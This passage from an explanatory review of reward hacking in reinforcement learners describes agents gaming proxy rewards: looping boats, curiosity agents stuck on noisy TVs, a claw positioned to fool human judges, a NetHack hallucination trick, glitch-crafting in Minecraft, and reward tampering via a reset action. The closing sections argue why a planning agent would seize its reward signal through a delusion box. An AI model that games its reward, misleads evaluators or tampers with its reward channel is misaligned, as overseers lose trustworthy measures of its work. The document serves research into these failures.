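Unlike the boat's loop, camping also scores far lower than winning the game. The bot that won the competition had a median score of 5,300, while human runs that win the game average 6.98 million. Camping was only the best policy these programs could reach. It also puts the character at risk, because a character that does not explore runs out of food, and starvation was a common cause of death. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions score achievements along the way. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains on the score but reports a separate measure of progress, which lets researchers notice camping but does not train the learner to stop.

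### Rewards for novelty

When rewards are far apart, designers often add a bonus for reaching something new. Peter Whidden did this for an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red with PPO. His program shrank each screen image, compared it with stored images, and gave a reward if none was a close match. At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, animated flowers and people walking about kept producing images that counted as new. Collecting that reward was much easier than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that small animations no longer triggered the reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

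Researchers know this as the noisy-TV problem, after the thought experiment of an agent that stops exploring a building because it has come across a television showing random static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, turned the thought experiment into a real one. Their agent also learned with PPO, but a second network produced its reward. This network tried to predict what the agent would observe next, and the agent earned the size of the error:

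r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, φ(x′) is a compressed description of the next observation, and f(x, a) is the network's prediction of φ(x′). The system learns a model of its environment but uses it only to compute the reward, not to pick actions. PPO treats the prediction error like any other reward. The system is therefore a mixed case, although the part that picks actions is model-free.

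The reward for a predictable event fades as the network learns to predict it, which pushes the agent to new places, but the reward for a random event never does. If a lamp shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the network trains.

A bonus for unpredictable observations worked in most settings. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with only this bonus and no reward from the game. With one way of compressing the observations, the agents collected more game points than a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers then put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent could now produce unpredictable images at any time, and it learned to reach the goal drastically more slowly. Some agents still learned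 to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because the network never gets better at predicting it. A later remedy compresses each observation into features that reflect only what the agent's actions can influence. These features leave out a television playing in the background, but the method fails in the maze of Burda and colleagues, where the agent's actions change the picture.

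In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television with it through a maze and can watch it at any step. The television did not affect an ordinary PPO learner without a novelty bonus, so the fault lies in the bonus and not in PPO. Only one of the learners with a bonus did better than the plain version, and only slightly (0.9 against 0.85).

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. PPO with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much time in that room as a goal-reaching method with no such bonus. PPO's success rate fell by about 11 per cent, and the other method's fell by 8 per cent. A learner can evidently waste a lot of time on noise and lose little of its success, at least in a maze this small.

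### Judges with blind spots

In 2017 a team at OpenAI tried to replace hand-written rewards with human judgement. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. The published experiments combined this approach with A2C and TRPO, two model-free policy-gradient methods.

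One of the robots was supposed to grasp an object, and the people judging it saw the scene from a single angle. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A robot can learn this trick without any concept of an evaluator, although OpenAI wrote that policies like this one "trick the evaluators". Lining up a claw with an object is much easier than gripping it, so early clips presumably showed this by accident. If people preferred those clips, the reward for such positions rose and the robot used them more often. The robot that blocks the camera in Armstrong's toy model works in the same way, but researchers observed this one in an actual training run.

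Learners can also exploit flaws in a reward computed by another network. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT language model for too long on a reward from a second network, which rated how positive a text was. The model steered every story towards a wedding party. Usually the transition was smooth, but at least once the model broke off a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. According to Christiano, a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is the highest-scoring way to continue almost any story. Unlike the boat, this model had already learned from human text on many subjects before the reward narrowed its output to one.

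Even a simple programmed check can fail. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train agents for a NetHack task in which the player has to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. To encourage exploration, they added a reward based on a language model's assessments of progress in the game. Their agent passed the check for success in 40 per cent of its attempts, far better than earlier methods, which had often failed completely. But recordings showed that the agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold makes the character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as finding the Oracle.

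This comes close to reward tampering, because the agent changed the input to the check without completing the task. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the added reward made their agent explore more widely and so reach rarer parts of the game.

A similar fault appeared in OpenAI's Video PreTraining project, which trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent first learned to imitate human players from videos, then trained with reinforcement learning, earning a reward for each new item it obtained. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory at the right moment, the game displays the item without having made it. The displayed item is unusable, but the reward program counted it. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way, so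 it never had a real table and could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

A second version of the agent, which had additional training on the opening minutes of human games, did not get stuck on this glitch. The researchers attributed this to its already strong habit of crafting things properly. Properly made tools lead to further rewards that the phantom ones cannot, so once an agent reaches those rewards regularly, exploiting the glitch yields less reward than playing normally. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the loop yielded more reward than finishing the race, so greater skill at racing would not have led the agent to stop looping.

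### Faults in the environment

In other cases the reward measured roughly what the designers wanted, but the learner earned it in a way they had believed impossible. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team earned anything for touching an object.

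An early version of the playground had no edges. The hiders, who get a head start, picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers closed off the playground and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside a square 18 metres wide. The hiders later found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

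Box surfing, the most famous of these exploits, appeared late in the hide-and-seek training. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them in place. The researchers thought this would be the final stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If the agent grips the box underneath it while doing so, the box moves with it.

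As with Armstrong's camera trick, the seekers did not have to find the whole sequence at once. They had been climbing ramps for more than 250 million games before they surfed, and the last step, seeing a hider, already earned a reward.

Whether box surfing counts as reward hacking is debatable. The seekers did find the hiders, and Baker and colleagues present the behaviour as one stage in a series of strategies. The researchers did not need to fix it, because the hiders began to lock every box before building their shelter. Dharna and colleagues include it on the grounds that the designers had hoped for strategies a human player might try, without relying on faulty physics. The hiders who ran off with a wall are a stronger example because they ended the intended game.

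Jakob Foerster, another creator of the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about a second exploit, which appeared in early experiments without the reward for damage. The benchmark's simpler option gives 1 for a victory and −1 for a defeat, which is very nearly what the designers wanted, so the exploit did not come from a badly chosen reward. Rewards rose during training, and the team believed that the learners were getting better at fighting. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units run out of the area in which the learners controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in opponent program, a fairly competent player, then took command of the units and fought the battle for the learners.

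Running in one direction is far easier to learn than coordinated fighting, and a victory earned the same reward either way. Dharna and colleagues write that the team changed how the environment handled its boundary so that the built-in program could no longer intervene. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a related safeguard in the published version. Idle units in the ordinary game return fire without an order, so they replaced the learners' units with modified copies that do nothing until a learner commands them.

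### Famous cases of other kinds

Many of the best-known stories of machines finding unintended shortcuts don't involve model-free reinforcement learning. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without the capacitors an engineer would normally use. The algorithm scored each circuit on its output, kept the better ones and varied them. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without oscillating properly. It acted as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to be stable enough during each 2-millisecond measurement. Karl Sims also used artificial evolution in 1994, when he produced tall creatures that covered ground by falling over. Evolutionary search needs no more foresight than Q-learning, but it selects among complete designs and doesn't pass credit back from a reward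 to earlier actions.

CycleGAN is a more distant example because it takes no actions over time and receives no reward, so it is not a reinforcement learner. It is a pair of image translators that Casey Chu and colleagues (2017) trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. A map contains too little detail to restore the photograph, but the system found a loophole in its training objective by hiding the missing information in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see.

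Some of the other programs did look ahead. Tom Murphy's 2013 game-playing program, which paused Tetris forever when it was about to lose, tried out possible inputs in an emulator, a perfect model of the game, before choosing one. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a Doom player inside a learned simulator, where it found ways to stop monsters from firing. That case is different because the player exploited a flaw in the model.

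### What a collection of surprises can prove

Dharna and colleagues gathered their cases by issuing a public call and writing to researchers they thought might have a story. The call asked for occasions on which an AI system "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, and the other ten come from published interviews, papers and posts. The collection excludes training runs in which the agent did what its designers wanted.

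The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. In the second StarCraft case, the rising reward looked like success until somebody watched the battles, and a team that had looked only at the reward curve would have had nothing to report. The selection therefore errs in both directions, and nobody knows by how much. Nor can the twenty-six stories be used to estimate how often exploits occur, since they could have come from a thousand training runs or ten million.

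The accounts also vary in quality. Several rest on one researcher's memory of experiments from years earlier, with no count of how many runs showed the behaviour. In the NetHack story, programmers had at least partly written the strategy attributed to the learners. In some cases the researchers themselves do not know what happened. Michael Dennis and colleagues, for example, had a program that applied disturbing forces to two robot learners and earned more reward the further the first outscored the second. It seemed to disturb the first robot less than the second, but the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

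There is strong evidence that these learners take shortcuts, but how often they do so is harder to establish. Researchers observed the behaviours directly, usually knew which rule or fault led to the reward, and in several cases saw the behaviours stop after they changed it. The learners included a relative of Q-learning from the 1990s as well as later actor-critic methods and PPO, and their rewards came from game scores, prediction errors and human opinions. Calculating a rate would also require counting the runs in which no shortcut appeared. Lyu and colleagues did this, but their rate applies only to language models in which they had planted the junk answers beforehand.

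## Why does the learner stay at a reward source once it has found one?

Most of the learners in these accounts kept using a shortcut until someone changed the reward or the environment. A learner may stay at a source of reward for at least three reasons. Staying may be the best policy under the proxy reward. Another behaviour may earn more reward, but the learner has stopped exploring and never tries it. Or the source may disrupt training so much that the learner never learns the task.

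### When staying is the best policy

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal model of the case in which the learner is right, by its own reward, to stay. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process and split the reward in two. A true reward function Ṙ gives the reward that the designers intended for each state, and a corruption function C turns it into the number that the learner receives. The observed reward in state s is

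R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The function C, which maps true reward to observed reward, changes nothing in most states. If standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor so that it always reads 1, C turns every true reward into 1 there. The model also covers the boat in CoastRunners, where the lagoon has a high observed reward and a true reward of 0. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the learner collected than an agent with full knowledge of the environment would have.

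A learner cannot tell from rewards alone that it has found a corrupt state. The proof pairs any environment whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a second one, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. A learner has the same experiences in both environments and so behaves the same way, but whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. If every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations would also fit a genuine shower reward and a corrupt cake reward.

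Everitt and colleagues then ran several learners on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. The other tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. At each step the learner could move in four directions or stay put, and reaching a goal did not end the run. Each learner had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average reward per step at the end.

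| Learner | Observed reward, one goal tile | True reward, one goal tile | True reward, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.0085 | 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

The Q-learner spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile because staying there was the best policy under the reward it received. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying on the corrupt tile forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in observed reward, while staying on a goal tile is worth 9. With one goal tile, the learner would have earned nearly twelve times as much true reward by standing still on an ordinary tile. It had ample opportunity to learn the goal tiles' rewards, since it trained for a million steps on only 25 tiles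 and took a random action on one step in ten throughout.

Softmax Q-learning can choose any action but favours those with higher Q-values. It left the corrupt tile more often, which reduced its observed reward by more than a quarter, and with one goal tile its true reward was still lower than that of an ordinary tile. This randomness mostly moves the learner to neighbouring tiles rather than to the goal.

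The quantilising agent explores until it has seen every tile, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, rather than choosing the tile with the highest observed reward, and stays there. With four goal tiles, four of the five qualifying tiles are genuine, so a random pick should earn 0.72 on average, close to the reported results. With one goal tile, the same two tiles qualify at all three thresholds, so the agent should earn about 0.45 at each. The reported averages were lower, and far lower at the two higher thresholds, and the paper does not explain why. The experiment is best read as an illustration, since the researchers gave the corrupt tile the highest observed reward.

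The boat in CoastRunners fits the same pattern, and so does the loop in the hypothetical racing game at a discount factor of 0.99.

A small change in the size of a repeatable reward can decide whether a learner stays at its source. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a learner with PPO in a grid world with a goal that gives a reward once and, on the opposite side, a tile that gives a bonus on every visit. Prasad calls the tile a drug because the project models psychological disorders in artificial agents. The learner spent at most 2 per cent of its time on the tile at the two smallest bonuses, but 50 and 76 per cent at the two largest. Above a bonus of about 0.05, it abandoned the goal altogether. In a three-dimensional environment where the learner saw only images, it also spent between 63 and 78 per cent of its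 time at the drug, and none when the drug gave no reward.

### When the learner has stopped looking

A source can also hold a learner after it has ceased to be the best option, as the emptied arm of the T-maze held the model-free robot. Suppose that the source has a Q-value of 10, as it did there, but the alternative has a Q-value of only 1. At the same learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value of the source after n unrewarded visits is

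10 × 0.9ⁿ.

It is 1.09 after 21 visits and 0.98 after 22, and only then does the learner prefer the alternative.

This calculation assumes that each visit ends the run. If the learner can remain at the source, the Q-value fades much more slowly, because each update adds the discounted value of being there at the next step, which is the same outdated Q-value. At a discount factor of 0.9, each visit then removes only 1 per cent of the Q-value, and the switch takes 230 visits. At 0.99 it takes 2,302. Designers choose high discount factors so that a learner will work towards distant goals, but these also make it slow to leave a source that no longer gives reward.

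The learner may never leave if it has not tried the alternative, whose Q-value may still be at its starting value of 0. Once the source is empty, its Q-value shrinks towards 0 but never falls below it, so the learner will keep visiting the source forever unless it sometimes explores instead of taking the action with the highest Q-value.

Visits to the source also correct only the values near it. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) proposed a test of this. A learner first trains in an environment with two end points, one of which pays more. The experimenters then change the reward at that end point so that the other becomes the better choice, and let the learner gather experience only in the area around the change. Finally, they let it train in the whole environment and measure how much more training it needs. To pass without more training, a learner must apply what it learned near the change to places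 it has not visited since. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes this as an ability "classically associated with model-based learning". A simple Q-learner that starts far from the change still heads for the old end point, because its values there stay the same until it travels those routes again.

A learner that keeps visiting a source gets evidence when the reward stops. When Prasad removed the drug bonus and continued training, the share of time that learners spent on the tile fell to zero, compared with 68 per cent for learners that kept the bonus. Avoidance lasted longer. In one environment, learners took a long detour around a tile that gave a penalty on the short route to the goal. After Prasad removed the penalty, they used the short route only 20 per cent of the time, because a learner on the detour gets no evidence that the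 penalty is gone. Adding a reward for reaching the avoided route also failed, because the learners did not go there to collect it. A temporary penalty on the detour worked, and the learners chose the short route 90 per cent of the time after that penalty had faded out.

These results come from as few as five runs per condition, but the explanation applies to any learner that gathers its own data. If the learner overestimates the value of its reward source, it corrects that estimate each time it visits, but it doesn't correct its estimate of a better route that it never takes. Underestimating the alternatives can therefore keep it at the source for longer than overestimating the source does.

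Policy-gradient methods run into the same difficulty by another path. They usually have no separate rule for exploration, so they try an action only as often as the policy's own probabilities allow. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, use the term "self-trapping" for what follows. They study softmax policies, which hold a numerical preference for each action and convert the preferences into probabilities. When there is only one state, the preference for action a changes at the rate

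π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the probability of the action, r(a) its reward, and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. An action that the policy rarely takes gains slowly, however good it is.

In one example, three actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent. The average reward is 0.149. The preference for the action paying 0.9 grows 4.4 times as fast as the preference for the best action, mainly because the policy takes it five times as often. The policy therefore moves toward the second-best action, and the difference in growth rates widens as it does. If the action paying 0.9 reached 90 per cent, with 1 per cent on the best action and 9 per cent on the worst, its preference would grow 37 times as fast as the best action's. The worst action contributes to this by pulling the average reward below 0.9, so the policy still learns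 to favour the second-best action.

The policy needed more than 7,000 updates to escape the inferior action. Chance did not cause the delay, because each update used the true rewards of all three actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that a policy with a bad start stayed near an inferior action for about 8 million updates. In theory, exact updates of this kind always reach the best policy eventually, but as with the convergence theorem for Q-learning, the guarantee is little use if training ends first.

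In practice, learners must estimate their updates from the actions they take, and a nearly certain policy almost always takes the same one. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, show that as a policy approaches certainty, both the average update and its random variation shrink towards zero. In their example, a policy always takes an action with an average reward of 0 while another action would give 1. The standard update is exactly zero even if the rewards fluctuate, so the policy does not change. One cause they list is a change in the environment after the policy has converged. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, find a related effect in learners that use neural networks. Since the agent's behaviour determines its future data, performance can stall on a series of plateaus while the agent learns one thing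 at a time.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that language models get stuck in this way too. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid worlds. In one, Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps and reward it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger ones reached an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models found the exploit immediately and never sampled a full lap.

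The paper's figures suggest that exploration may not have mattered much here. A larger model that completed laps without this training earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the exploit did. The estimated maximum of about 50 was inferred from the original benchmark, but the paper's episodes were limited to 50 steps. If training used the same limit, a learner that discovered the lap would have gained almost nothing by switching to it.

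Another of their grid worlds, Island Navigation, offers better evidence, because its observed reward is also its true reward. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. It loses a point for each step, and entering the water ends the episode, so the models learned to walk straight into the water, which loses fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have scored about 45. The models with up to 7 billion parameters kept walking into the water, and one of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal. Giving credit to single steps instead of whole episodes did not help, and neither did a small entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. A bonus ten times as large made the models' output incoherent.

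### When the source prevents learning

A learner that settles too early has at least learned something, whereas *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes learners that stayed close to random behaviour throughout training, even though they could collect reward from a nearby source at any moment.

Metoyer's reward is modelled on needs such as hunger. The agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and opening a door removes the need to open. The program squares the three numbers and adds them up to get the drive D, and it rewards the agent for each fall in the drive:

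rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

A reward of this kind looks hard to abuse, because no policy can earn more than 0.75 from it in an episode. When the rewards of an episode are added together, all the intermediate values cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T.

The starting drive, D₀, is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive, D_T, can't be negative. The limit holds whatever the agent does to its needs, and also when the rewards are discounted.

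Metoyer combined this reward with an ordinary reward for success in two small tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in some runs it set all three needs to zero, so using it was reward tampering. Using it on the first step earns the full 0.75 at once.

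An agent does better by solving the task, even with the reset action available. An episode without success earns at most 0.75. Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task for good solutions, and the best solution found on each layout included one or two presses and had a discounted return of at least 1.46.

PPO nevertheless solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, it solved none of 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it. In one DoorKey setting, adding the reward for relieving needs to the task reward raised PPO's successes from 11 of 20 runs to all 20, so that reward was not harmful in itself. When Metoyer also added the reset action, PPO solved only 1 of 20 runs.

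In the DoorKey runs with the reset action, the agents' policies stayed close to random rather than settling into a habit of pressing reset. Metoyer measured this randomness by entropy. The median was between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for a policy that picks among seven actions with equal probability. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about 15 per cent, and they typically wandered until time ran out. A random player would press reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. Metoyer therefore cautions against summarizing the result as "PPO learns to tamper". It is safer to say that PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse, and it presses reset more often when the needs grow faster.

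Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random player presses about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, and each press clears all three needs, so random behaviour probably collects most of the available relief. The trained agents, which were nearly random, collected between 93 and 96 per cent of the 0.75. The agent mainly has left to learn when to press, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may mask the rare reward for success.

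The training records are consistent with this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, typically after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success declined. The agents had sampled the better outcome without learning to reach it reliably, so a shortage of exploration does not explain the result. However, Metoyer used only one setting for PPO's entropy bonus, which pushes policies towards randomness and may partly explain why these policies stayed random.

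A charge for each press restored the task. Metoyer tried three prices in the DoorKey setting with slow growth:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, that policy stops pressing when the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected PPO to be less sensitive to the penalty and predicted that at 0.1 it would keep pressing and solve about 3 runs in 20. It solved all 20, although it learned more slowly than without the reset action. The rewards from random play may explain why PPO didn't keep acting randomly. A random player presses 91 times per episode and gains at most 0.75 in relief from doing so. At a penalty of 0.1, those presses lose 9.1, far more than they gain. At 0.01,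 they lose only 0.91, which the relief nearly offsets.

Metoyer also looked for reward farming in runs without the reset action, where an agent can drop the key and pick it up again whenever its need to grasp has grown back. In DoorKey, none of 20 runs settled into this pattern when each need grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The farming agents did worse overall because their other two needs went unrelieved. Those trained at a growth rate of 1/20 had an average discounted return of −0.94, while the best solution Metoyer found returned at least 0.97 on every layout. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them stopped, and every run solved the task. The DoorKey farming also disappeared when Metoyer switched off a standard step in PPO that rescales the estimated advantages of actions within each batch. Whether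 the same reward leads to farming can therefore depend on the task and on a detail of the algorithm.

One possible explanation is that farming becomes a habit before the agent first finds the goal. Metoyer called this a learning trap and tested it by starting agents in the goal room early in training, so that they would find the larger reward sooner. The prediction was that 0 to 4 of 20 runs would farm, but 10 did, compared with 9 of 20 without the early help. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which briefly encountering a larger reward is enough to stop the agent from farming. It doesn't rule out every version, because starting in the goal room teaches the agent only the last few moves, not how to get through the locked door.

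These experiments cover two small tasks and one algorithm, almost always with the same settings. Of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer wrote down in advance, 9 failed, including the learning trap and the prediction about the penalty of 0.1. The effect of the reset action is large and appeared in both tasks, so it is much better established than any explanation for it.

### Rats, drugs and a game of Snake

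Comparisons between these learners and addicted animals go back to the self-stimulating rats that Olds and Milner described in 1954. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, likens a rat's push on the bar to an action by which a reinforcement learner raises its own observed reward. In this description every push was rewarded, so the rat most closely resembles the Q-learner on the corrupt tile, and the comparison does not require a habit that continues after the reward stops.

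One theory of drug addiction holds that the learned value of a drug can keep rising with every dose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prediction error shrinks as the estimate catches up with the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 10 produces errors of 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and the estimated value levels off at 10. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries this kind of error signal in the brain. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, which adds an error that learning can never cancel. If the drug keeps the error at 2 or more after every dose, the value of taking it rises by at least 0.2 each time, without limit, and eventually exceeds the value of any natural reward.

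Later evidence for Redish's model is mixed. *Disordered gambling*, a review from 2014, notes that dopamine recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine show a response to both the drug and the cue that predicts it, as the model implies. Results in humans were less clear. The review also objects that, under the model, only drugs can be addictive, which is a problem for anyone who regards compulsive gambling as an addiction.

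*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) presents a rival model and raises two further difficulties. Earlier models predict that harm immediately after drug use has no effect on motivation, even in a new user, but in animal experiments this indifference develops only after prolonged drug-taking. The second difficulty is blocking, in which an animal that already expects an outcome from one signal learns little about another signal presented alongside it. If the error a drug produces never vanished, the animal should keep learning about the added signal, but blocking does occur with drugs. Redish's idea has still survived in some form. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) treats a persistently positive error as a leading hypothesis about why drug cues trigger craving.

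The model may be a good account of the brain, but it does not describe an ordinary Q-learner, whose errors do cancel. On Everitt and colleagues' grid, the value of staying on the corrupt tile cannot exceed 10, however long the learner stays.

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, nevertheless looked for addiction in Q-learners that played Snake on an 8 by 8 board. A healthy seed pays 20 points and makes the snake one cell longer. A "drug" pays k times as much but makes the snake u cells longer, and a long snake is more likely to run into itself and end the game. Behzadan and colleagues define addictive behaviour as the pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. They derive a condition that is meant to guarantee it:

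(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀,

where n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length of 4. The right-hand side is 60.

One group of learners had a harmless drug, which brought neither points nor growth. A second group had a drug with k = 1.5 and u = 4, and a third had one with k = 6 and u = 8. The second and third groups scored lower than the first. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

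The experiment only weakly supports the theory behind it. Behzadan and colleagues state that k = 6 meets the condition, but at their discount factor of 0.9 the left-hand side is only 5.6. To meet the condition, k would have to exceed 55. They also require u to be larger than k, so a single drug would almost fill the board. The lower scores are also hard to interpret, because a snake that grows by four or eight cells at a time faces a harder game than one whose drugs do nothing. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that their learners may have been stuck in a local optimum, which more exploration could fix. If so, the snakes settled too early, and no separate mechanism of addiction is needed to explain their behaviour.

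## Will such a learner take over its own reward signal?

A model-free learner will tamper with its reward signal if it stumbles on tampering often enough and tampering raises its reward. Until then, its training gives it no particular tendency to try. Metoyer's agents had a tampering action among their seven basic moves, so they came across it almost at once, whereas a robot that would have to unlock a cabinet and rewire a sensor may never discover it. The older expectation that any capable reward maximiser would take over its reward signal comes from reasoning about agents that plan ahead.

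### Why a planner would seize its reward

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the argument precise with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent and can rewrite whatever the agent observes, including its reward. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program for the box. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

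Their agent follows AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weighs each by its probability, and values its possible actions as follows:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w·u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, ρ(o | ha) is the agent's probability of observing o after taking action a, u(h) is the latest reward, and w is a weight that is zero for rewards beyond the agent's planning horizon. Each line refers to the other, so before acting, the agent works out what it would observe, what it would do next, and so on up to the horizon.

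Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the existence of a delusion box, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), where r̄ is the average reward the agent expects from honest work. Using the box is therefore the better choice as soon as

p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their own observations would use the box too. Of the four kinds they compare, only the agent built to seek knowledge would not keep using it, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself.

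In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its value of p is as high as their argument requires. They don't address how the agent arrives at that value, which is the hard part for a model-free learner.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a more everyday example. An agent gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, they write, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can make its sensors report the maximum reward. In their formal version, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

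V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r,

where B(s | a) is the probability that it assigns to reaching state s by action a, and B(r | s) is the probability that it assigns to observing reward r there. It tampers when it predicts that a state with a corrupted sensor will show full reward. Everitt and Hutter note that most model-based agents rest on beliefs of this kind.

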